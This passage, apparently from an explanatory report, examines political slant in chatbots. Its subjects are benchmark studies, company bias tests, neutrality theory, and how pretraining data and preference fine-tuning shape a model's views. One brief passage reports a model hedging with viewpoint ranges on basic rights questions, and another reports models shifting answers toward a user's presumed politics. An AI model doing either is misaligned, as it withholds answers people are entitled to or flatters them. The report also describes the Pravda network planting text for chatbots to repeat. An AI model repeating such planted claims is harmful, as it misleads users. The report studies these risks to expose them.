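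Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a clear tendency on an issue when at least half its texts fall into one category. With neutral wording, all ten models in the published version showed a clear tendency on at least 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues: it was balanced on 69 and took a side on 111. Some of those 111 were issues like domestic violence, where hardly anyone wants balance. But the model also consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans.

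Forced quiz answers can mislead. GPT-4o-mini nearly always wrote balanced texts on the ethics of abortion. A quiz with only four degrees of agreement doesn't allow a balanced answer, so the model must refuse or take a side that it rarely takes in an essay. A quiz can also miss a political lean if a model declines to answer a question but writes one-sided blog posts about the same subject.

For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the texts with the views of American voters on iSideWith, a website where people record their political positions. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), the models were on average 0.27 from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican voters. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided at −0.04, while the models were near −0.5, which puts them to the left of both parties. Twenty issues are not many, though, and people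 who choose to record their politics on a website may not be typical voters.

The models also leaned the same way. On a measure that runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for complete difference, even the least similar pair averaged below 0.03 across all issues. The clearest exceptions concerned China. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen mostly wrote favourably about its political system, while the other models tended to criticise it. The ten models included Grok-3-mini from xAI, which Elon Musk owns. Whatever he wanted from Grok, the version the researchers tested in July 2025 wrote much like its rivals.

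### Six models on Swedish politics

A year later, Grok did stand out in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The researchers adapted IssueBench for Sweden's parliamentary election, using 97 proposals from online voter guides, which match users to parties, and ten of their own. With 77 writing tasks in three wordings, they had 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total. They ran the prompts in Swedish between 30 July and 12 August 2026.

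The table gives the number of issues, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts in the neutral wording were wholly supportive or balanced. The last column shows how closely the model's ranking of the issues, from most opposed to most supported, matched the other five models' rankings. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Wholly supportive | Balanced | Average correlation with the others |
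|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 0.79 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 0.63 |

No model produced mostly opposing texts on any issue, probably partly because of the wording. IssueBench uses neutral topics such as the legalisation of marijuana, but the Swedish issues are worded as proposals, and even a "neutral" prompt could request an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The models tended to write in favour of whatever was proposed. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals have opposite political leanings.

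Grok's scores on those two proposals were consistent. It was against a third legal gender and strongly for repeal (+1.92). The first result shows how Bruinsma and colleagues calculated a score. Of Grok's 77 texts on a third legal gender, 11 were wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and 3 were refusals. Without the refusals, the average is

(2×11 + 1×1 + 0×25 − 1×17 − 2×20) ÷ 74 = −0.46

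A quiz would have reduced those 74 texts to a single answer.

The models differed most on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants. Grok scored +1.22 and the other models averaged −0.03. Grok also more strongly favoured deporting people with dual citizenship (+1.55 against +0.68), banning burqas in public (+1.36 against +0.54) and allowing life sentences for teenagers (+1.07 against +0.36). Because Grok supported more proposals of every kind, some of these gaps may reflect a tendency to agree rather than conservatism, but that tendency cannot explain its opposition to a third legal gender.

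The comparison with Sweden's eight parties is less informative. The Social Democrats, the largest party, were nominally closest to all six models, though the conservative Moderates were almost as close to Grok, and none of the differences between parties was statistically reliable. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign of moderation. But the researchers recorded every party's position as ±1 or ±2, never 0, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts on every issue would still be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The distances in the study all lie between 1.45 and 1.92, so the scale could account for much of the apparent moderation.

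Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links Grok's results to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own politics. The results fit that explanation, but the study did not examine how Grok came to differ. It also used isolated prompts, so it did not test the effect of memory. The researchers released their paper before they had finished manually checking the language model that classified the texts.

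*ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, June 2026) describes an analysis in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya handled political questions very differently, some with clearer partisan slants than others. Arya comes from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. Including it would make the market look more varied than IssueBench's list of mainstream models does.

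### The companies' own tests

In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias that it had built for its own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, the neutral question on the US border with Mexico is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative question includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

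GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user did not ask for that, and refusing without a good reason. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the company reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions reduced objectivity the most.

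OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure counts all replies, including those about recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how often political replies are biased. The test does not cover web search. Outsiders could build a similar test from the ten sample questions and simplified grading instructions in the post, but they would need the full questions and instructions to check the scores.

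*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that gives the model pairs of matching requests. In an example about health care, one request comes from the Democratic side and the other from the Republican side. If the model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other, it would get a low score for even-handedness. The test also records how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses. It contains 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks that include essays, stories and jokes.

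| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The top four are too close to rank. GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trains to meet Anthropic's own standard of even-handedness. When GPT-5 graded a sample instead, its even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86 with Claude's. The two graders disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.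 The two graders agreed on 92 percent of individual pairs, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise, but the models could be making the same mistakes.

Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test with a different grader. This makes its results much easier to challenge than OpenAI's.

The paired test measures whether a model will help either side equally well when asked, which is close to steerable pluralism. It does not measure which way the model leans when the user asks for neither side, so Grok can do well on it and still lean to the right by default. In the Swedish study, Grok followed 93 percent of instructions to argue for a proposal and 97 percent of instructions to argue against one, much like its rivals.

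### Whether neutrality is possible

All these methods treat neutrality as achievable. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that it is not. They say that a moderate answer is itself a political position, and that silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares. No one could confirm that a model was neutral either, because its effects on politics are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. The people who write the training text and rate the answers also have biases. And because a model's output is partly random, even one that is neutral on average will give some slanted replies.

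One reply is that a weaker form of neutrality remains possible. Fisher and colleagues mention the view that a provider could justify its rules without assuming that any one idea of a good life is superior, if people accept tolerance as a starting point. One can also compare how a model treats two sides without locating an exact political centre. For example, giving one party three paragraphs and the other bullet points is unequal treatment wherever the centre lies. Fisher and colleagues accept much of this. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

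| Where it applies | Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user gets no information |
| One answer | Avoidance | It gives related facts only | The choice of facts can hint at a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Long answers and false balance |
| One answer | Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still persuade |
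| One system | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users alike | It ignores what a user needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's politics | It reinforces what users already think |
| One system | System transparency | The provider publishes the system's biases | The biases remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases compete | Users must know the biases and compare |

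Reasonable pluralism is close to Overton pluralism. Several of the other approximations conflict with one another. Some models turned conservative for a conservative user, and that shift brought them close to reflective neutrality but violated uniform neutrality. If Grok leans right, it is less neutral as a product but adds to neutrality through diversity. Fisher and colleagues say the market is not yet balanced in this way because most models lean liberal, which IssueBench also found.

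Refusal is the hardest approach to justify for everyday political questions, because it can keep people from learning about their own rights. Reasonable pluralism, which means presenting a range of reasonable viewpoints, suits contested topics better, but a chatbot can apply it too widely. Fisher and colleagues expected direct answers when they asked about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints 69 percent of the time. GPT-4o answered 65 percent of the same questions directly.

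### When the evidence favours one side

Surveys and readers' ratings both measure lean against public opinion. If most supporters of one party reject a well-supported finding, a model that states the finding will differ from them, and the survey method will record a lean. Correcting that lean would make the model less accurate. Fisher and colleagues worry that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so giving both equal space could mean including more falsehoods. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which training models to be truthful moved them to the left, so a lean can be a side effect of an aim that few people would oppose.

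This appeal to accuracy covers only some of what researchers have measured. Evidence about whether the death penalty deters murder cannot settle whether the state should be allowed to execute murderers. Harrison reports that Hall used the death penalty as an example of a subject on which people may agree about the facts but rank their values differently. The models' answers are more opposed to it than Democratic voters are. That opposition, like the support for gender-inclusive language in their answers, is hard to justify by accuracy alone.

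Many political questions combine facts with values. Humans are causing global warming, but that fact doesn't settle how much people should pay now to limit it. A chatbot that answers as if it did is slanted, even if every factual statement in its answer is true. As with coverage, a scorer would have to check the facts separately and measure slant only in the rest of the answer.

OpenAI's test partly does this, since it penalises one-sided coverage only on topics with several legitimate viewpoints, but OpenAI decides which topics those are. If a provider wrongly treats a contested topic as settled, or a settled fact as contested, its chatbot can repeat the mistake and still score well on the provider's own test.

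## How the supply and choice of training text shape a model's views

The left lean that researchers measured in most chatbots may begin in the text used for pretraining. Governments, publishers and website owners affect which text a provider can collect. A state can jail its critics and fill the web with its own articles, and a newspaper can put its archive behind a paywall. The provider then selects from the text it can reach. It discards pages it considers poor or harmful, decides how many times the model trains on the rest, and may pay for text it couldn't otherwise use. A state's control over supply can change a chatbot even if the provider has no political aims and has never dealt with that state.

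### How repetition changes a model

At each step of pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the training program then adjusts the model to make the word that actually came next more likely. Suppose the phrase "assisted dying is" appears 1,000 times in the training text, 700 times before "compassionate" and 300 times before "wrong". The total penalty for the model's predictions is

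penalty = −700 × log *p*(compassionate) − 300 × log *p*(wrong)

The training loss is smallest when the model gives "compassionate" a probability of 0.7 and "wrong" a probability of 0.3, matching the words' shares of the text. If a campaign group then puts the phrase with "wrong" on another 1,000 pages without changing anyone's mind, and the provider collects them all, the best probability for "compassionate" drops from 0.7 to 700 ÷ 2,000, or 0.35.

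Language models learn from similar passages, so if a thousand pages praise a law in different words, a model becomes more likely to praise it, even when answering a question that appears on none of them. A model may also memorise wording that is repeated exactly. Providers usually remove duplicate pages for this reason, but this can miss a stock phrase that appears on thousands of otherwise different pages.

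Providers also repeat some text on purpose. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde trained a model for 34 European languages. Small languages have little text online, so the company trained the model on some of that text up to two and a half times. Repetition increased the Latvian text from 9.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to 22.9 billion, while the company used the English text once. Tilde wanted to improve the model's grammar and vocabulary, but the repetition also gave more weight to any opinion common on the Latvian web. The company stopped at two and a half because the risk of memorisation rises at three or four repetitions.

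### Chinese state media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to follow the Chinese government's writing from the web into chatbots' answers. They started with two collections of Chinese news, which they call "state-coordinated media". One holds 530,694 newspaper articles that some of the researchers had earlier traced to scripts from the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

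The first study looked for this writing in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set of web pages. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences. The researchers set the threshold where human checkers thought at least 85 percent of pairs involved copying. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

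State-coordinated text was 12 times as common in this training set as text from Chinese Wikipedia when the researchers matched both in the same way. The often-quoted ratio of 41 counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site and leaves out the many sites that copy from it. Only 12 percent of the documents that matched state text came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites that had reused the wording, often in just part of a page.

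Commercial providers might have removed text from state-coordinated media before training. To check, the researchers chose about 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of those media and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, the first ten words of each phrase and counted how often each model produced nearly the same ending. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases. The state phrases were probably in the models' training data, although the test cannot show which sites they came from.

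The third study tested whether this kind of text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on general web pages without the state-coordinated material. They then gave all versions the same English fine-tuning. An LLM judge compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had only the fine-tuning.

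After retraining on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The other two sets of documents raised the figure by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, it said no and called China a democracy, but after 64,000 general web pages it still called China autocratic. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in Japanese and Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. English answers also shifted somewhat.

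This experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial chatbot. The model was trained on the Chinese documents last, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text. A commercial provider would normally mix such documents with the rest of its training text.

### The same question in two languages

If Chinese text mainly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model should give more favourable answers about China's government when a user writes in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers put 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. The assistants rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. On 191 questions about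 other subjects, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

With LLM judges and more questions, the pattern also held for GPT-4o and two Claude models. It was stronger in the larger models, at 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced their own questions with 952 that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party and that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

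The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in that language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were similar to those in English or slightly more critical.

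Peer review took almost a year and a half, according to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, and providers had retired nearly all of these models by the time the paper came out. The researchers therefore reran the main tests on models from 2026. In the rerun, the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the local-language answers tended to be, with a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries, including China. The project's *Model Audit* page reports that all nine new models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese.

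The rerun differs from the original in ways that affect some comparisons. It leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, and according to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions about the 37 countries, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. The new models also completed far more of the memorised phrases, but part of the increase may come from a change in instructions. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers told the new models to continue the text without comment, but did not give the older models this instruction.

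Comparing languages also misses any slant that a model shows in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English in only 59 percent of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. The comparison would also understate an American model's slant if state-coordinated text had affected its English answers too.

### What else could explain the gap

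The Llama experiment is the only study in which the researchers changed the training text and measured the result. Their experiments on commercial models varied the language of the question, which proves that language affects the answer but doesn't show why. The 37-country comparison and its rerun are correlational.

People who write in Chinese might think better of China than people who write in English, even without state influence. The Llama experiment gives this some support, since even the general web pages made the model more favourable to China. A model might also treat a question in Chinese as a sign that the user is Chinese and give the answer such a user would like. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, in which GPT-5 gave more right-leaning answers to a self-described Republican, makes that plausible.

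If national pride or flattery produced the gap, a question in Danish about Denmark should also get a more favourable answer than the same question in English, but the researchers found no such pattern in countries with a free press. State control of the media fits those results better, but countries with and without a free press also differ in other ways. Turkmenistan and Tajikistan probably have little online text of any kind, so a few official websites could dominate it even without censorship. Providers may also fine-tune their models less thoroughly in small languages.

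State-influenced text is the best single explanation for the full set of results, but nobody knows how much of the gap in a commercial model it accounts for. The researchers say they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence chatbots. China's government wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and the providers collected them along with the rest of their training text.

Other institutions could have the same effect, and Waight and colleagues name companies, interest groups and religious denominations as candidates. They expect the effect to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently and uses a language that is rare in training text and spoken mostly in one country. A smaller study of official vaccine schedules suggested that public health agencies already influence models this way.

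### The lean in open training sets

Most of the American models in the slant studies lean left on American politics, though no censor made them do so. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for a source of this lean in the training text of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled documents from each training set and had two language models label them left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

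| Training set | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
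| Preferred and rejected answers | Fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than nine documents in ten were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Labelling errors probably don't explain the imbalance. In a test on documents that people had already labelled, the method missed more of the left-leaning ones than the right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher.

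The researchers then compared the positions in the training text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and found a correlation of 0.88. This fits the idea that models get their political views from their training text. But eight issues is a small sample, and the positions in the different training sets were very similar, so a model trained on one set would match the others almost as well. A stronger test would compare models trained on texts with opposing positions.

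The researchers chose the three models because their training sets hardly overlap and different teams assembled and cleaned them. The political content was still much the same, which suggests that ordinary differences in selection have little effect when everyone draws on the same web. That similarity could limit the range of views across rival products.

### What providers keep and discard

Most filters have no political purpose. Tilde discarded documents with fewer than 50 words, too many capital letters or too much punctuation, because such pages are usually junk. Rules like these could still affect the mix of viewpoints, since a minimum length excludes an angry voter's 40-word comment but not a ministry's longer press release.

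Tilde also filtered by subject, which the company believes no developer had done before to counter propaganda. It first blocked the addresses of known disinformation sites in every language, including Russian state outlets that European Union law bans. It then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics and removed those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

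Bergmanis and colleagues defend the filter by pointing to Russian law. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, so Russian web pages on the war mostly express the view the state permits. A model trained on them would learn a consensus that the law had created. The argument has merit, but the filter removes documents by subject, whichever side they take, so it would remove an exile's essay against the war along with the propaganda. The developers accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums.

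No one knows whether the filter changed the model's views. The developers ran no political tests, because suitable ones don't exist for most of their languages, and they could not afford to train a second model without the filter for comparison. Tilde's case still shows that a provider can remove a subject from the training text in a language with a fairly simple program. A provider could use the same program to hide criticism of its owner, and users would have no obvious way to notice.

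Website owners influence which text is available for training. Many use a public file called robots.txt to ask automated collectors to stay away from some or all pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites with such a file disallowed at least one AI collector, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. Reputable sites kept adding restrictions between September 2023 and May 2025, while misinformation sites hardly changed theirs. State-owned outlets often have no paywall because they don't depend on subscribers. If providers respect these limits, new training text will contain less careful journalism and a larger share of free propaganda, although older copies and quotations of the journalism will remain available.

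A provider blocked by a publisher can buy a licence instead. Its choice of publishers then affects which viewpoints are in the training text, even if it chose on price alone. A company that licensed one liberal newspaper and no conservative one would add to the lean that Ceron and colleagues found. Licensing also helps the richest providers most. Some publishers have refused to let companies take their work for free, and the New York Times is suing to stop it. It is still unclear how much any single archive would change a model's answers on contested topics.

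Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. When Tilde fine-tuned its model to translate, 65 percent of the documents it used were news that Google's Gemma 2 had translated into English. The political effect is probably small for translation. But if a provider used a rival's model to write essays or sample answers on public questions, its own model could learn the rival's slant along with its style, which would make the two products more alike.

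Outsiders can check almost none of this for the leading chatbots. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) points out that AI companies do not give researchers access to their data sources. Waight and colleagues had to use an open training set and memorised phrases as indirect evidence, and Ceron and colleagues had to study models that few people use. Users see only the answers, and a provider that dropped a newspaper or a whole subject from its next training run would not have to tell anyone which one.

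### Text planted for models to find

Some publishers may already be aiming their text at models. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material in many languages. The network, which researchers call Pravda, published more than 3.6 million articles that year. It republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing its own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic that became known as LLM grooming.

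In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard editor McKenzie Sadeghi later argued in Lawfare that some of these failures come from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin claims, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim, and 34, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came in response to very specific questions on matters that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute them to "data voids", where a chatbot uses poor sources because it finds no good ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing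 its full list of questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it.

The lower figure is probably closer to what ordinary users see, although it comes from 13 English questions asked on a single day. Some answers that did not support the claims were still poor. About a third of those that cited a Pravda site without endorsing it presented the site as one of the "conflicting reports", which is false balance on a question of fact.

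The two explanations are also compatible, because a data void can explain why planted text works without ruling out that someone planted it. A propagandist would do best on subjects that nobody else covers, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots.

Neither audit shows whether planted text has changed what models learn in pretraining. The chatbots could search the web, so they could link to a Pravda page that was not in their training data. To separate the effects of search and training, researchers would have to repeat the questions with search switched off, or compare models from before and after the network appeared. Both audits also tested false factual claims, so they reveal little about whether planted text changes answers on contested topics, such as how much military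 aid Ukraine should get.

Providers can remove the Pravda sites by address, as Tilde did. The Chinese state's wording is much harder to remove this way, because only about an eighth of the matching documents in CulturaX were on known government and news sites. The rest were on ordinary websites.

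## How fine-tuning narrows or shifts the views a model gives

A provider can try to correct a slant during fine-tuning if it cannot filter that slant out of its training text. But fine-tuning can also add a slant that the text did not have, or reduce several views to one. Part of this narrowing comes from the mathematics of training on ratings, so it would happen even if the provider had no political aims.

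### From ratings to rewards

Fine-tuning usually begins with sample answers, written by people or by other models, which the new model learns to imitate. Training on human ratings comes next. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a paid rater picks the better one. After many thousands of these choices, the provider trains a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The gap between two scores has to predict how raters will choose:

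share of raters who prefer answer 1 = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(reward 1 − reward 2))]

A gap of 0 means an even split. If 60 percent of raters prefer the first answer, the gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

The provider then trains the chatbot to write answers that earn high rewards. Without any limit, the chatbot might drift toward strange text that happens to score well but that no rater would like. The provider therefore subtracts a penalty for straying from the pretrained model, so that training maximises

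average reward − β × distance from the pretrained model

The distance measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers have changed. The provider chooses β, and a small β means a weak penalty. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

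new probability = original probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of original probability × exp(reward ÷ β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a pretrained model supports legalising assisted dying in 60 percent of its answers and opposes it in 40 percent, and 60 percent of raters prefer the supportive answer. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the opposing answer can have a reward of 0 and the supportive one a reward of ln 1.5. With β = 1, fine-tuning multiplies the supportive view's weight by 1.5, from 0.6 to 0.9, and leaves the opposing view's weight at 0.4. The supportive share rises to 0.9 ÷ 1.3, or about 69 percent. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, so the weights are 34.6 and 0.4 and the supportive share is about 99 percent.

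This example assumes that the model can give only two answers, that raters respond to the view and not to the writing, that the reward model fits their choices perfectly, and that training continues until it reaches the best possible result. In practice, providers often stop training earlier. They also rarely publish β, whose effect depends on the scale of the rewards, so 99 percent is not an estimate for any real chatbot. The direction of the shift is more reliable than its size. As Dierking and colleagues point out, a slight majority among raters can become a strong preference for the majority's view.

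This is troubling on contested topics because the reward model averages over raters. A 60-40 result can mean that the first answer is slightly better and every rater picks it a little more often than not, or that 60 percent of raters firmly hold one view and 40 percent firmly hold the other. The data are the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same gap of 0.41. Giving the first answer almost every time serves everyone in the first case, but in the second it means that training has reduced the view of 40 percent of raters to 1 percent of the answers.

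### Whose ratings, and what raters like

The choice of raters could also change the mix of answers substantially. If β stays at 0.1 but 45 percent of raters prefer the supportive answer instead of 60 percent, the same calculation gives that view about 17 percent of the answers instead of 99 percent.

A provider could shift its chatbot's views by recruiting raters in another country or rewriting their guidelines, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. There is no good public evidence that a large provider has done this for political reasons. A small panel of raters could also shift those views by accident. OpenAI used a team of about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and they were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, according to its 2022 paper. They were not a representative sample of world opinion on a question such as assisted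 dying, and OpenAI did not claim they were.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that raters also prefer typical text, meaning text to which a pretrained model gives a high probability. This preference has little to do with their politics. The study used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings, in which both answers in each pair had the same score for correctness. Raters still tended to call the more typical answer more helpful, perhaps because people like what is familiar and easy to process, as psychologists have long found.

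To see the effect, suppose an answer's reward is its true quality plus a bonus of α times the logarithm of its original probability. The solution then becomes

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another. Now suppose that raters are evenly divided on assisted dying, so that neither answer has the higher quality. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the supportive view grows from 60 to about 94 percent just because it was already the more common one. The exact figure means little, since the estimate of α comes from ratings of general helpfulness. But any positive α favours the more common view, so a modest lean in the training text could become a strong one in the chatbot, even with a perfectly balanced panel.

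### How much variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of diversity at each post-training stage of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released intermediate versions. The "Think" version learned to reason step by step from sample answers by two other models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The "Instruct" version started from the first stage of Think and then learned from a broader set of examples. A third version, RL-Zero, skipped the sample answers and was trained directly on rewards.

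The researchers collected 16 answers to each question in 15 sets of tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Version | After sample answers | After pairs of preferred and rejected answers | After rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
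| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Ratings are therefore only part of the explanation. The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating two teachers, before any training on preferences. On questions from PRISM, which also supplied most of OvertonBench's questions, its variety fell by 78 percent. Training on rewards removed little variety in RL-Zero, but those rewards were mostly for things like correct mathematics and code, so this is little evidence of how rewards based on opinions would affect variety.

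Some of the lost variety came from the pretrained model's wrong or irrelevant answers, which a provider wants to remove. For tasks with an answer key, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83 percent of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing, but on a set of programming problems only 38 percent remained. Contested topics have no answer key, so the researchers could not separate the two kinds of loss there. Their measure also compares whole texts and doesn't show whether two similar answers take the same side.

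Fine-tuning does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, a model's output can be more varied than the human text it should match. But the narrowing can be extreme. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), fine-tuned models that were supposed to choose evenly among options gave the same one in more than 94 percent of calls.

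Fine-tuned models often still contain the variety missing from their answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name an American state, they kept answering California or Texas. But when the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for several states with a probability for each, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a large body of web text. Similarly, a chatbot might correctly report that 60 percent of a country supports assisted dying and 30 percent opposes it, yet give the same verdict on assisted dying in a hundred separate conversations. Someone who asks for a recommendation only once would not see that other answers were possible.

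### Several views in one longer answer

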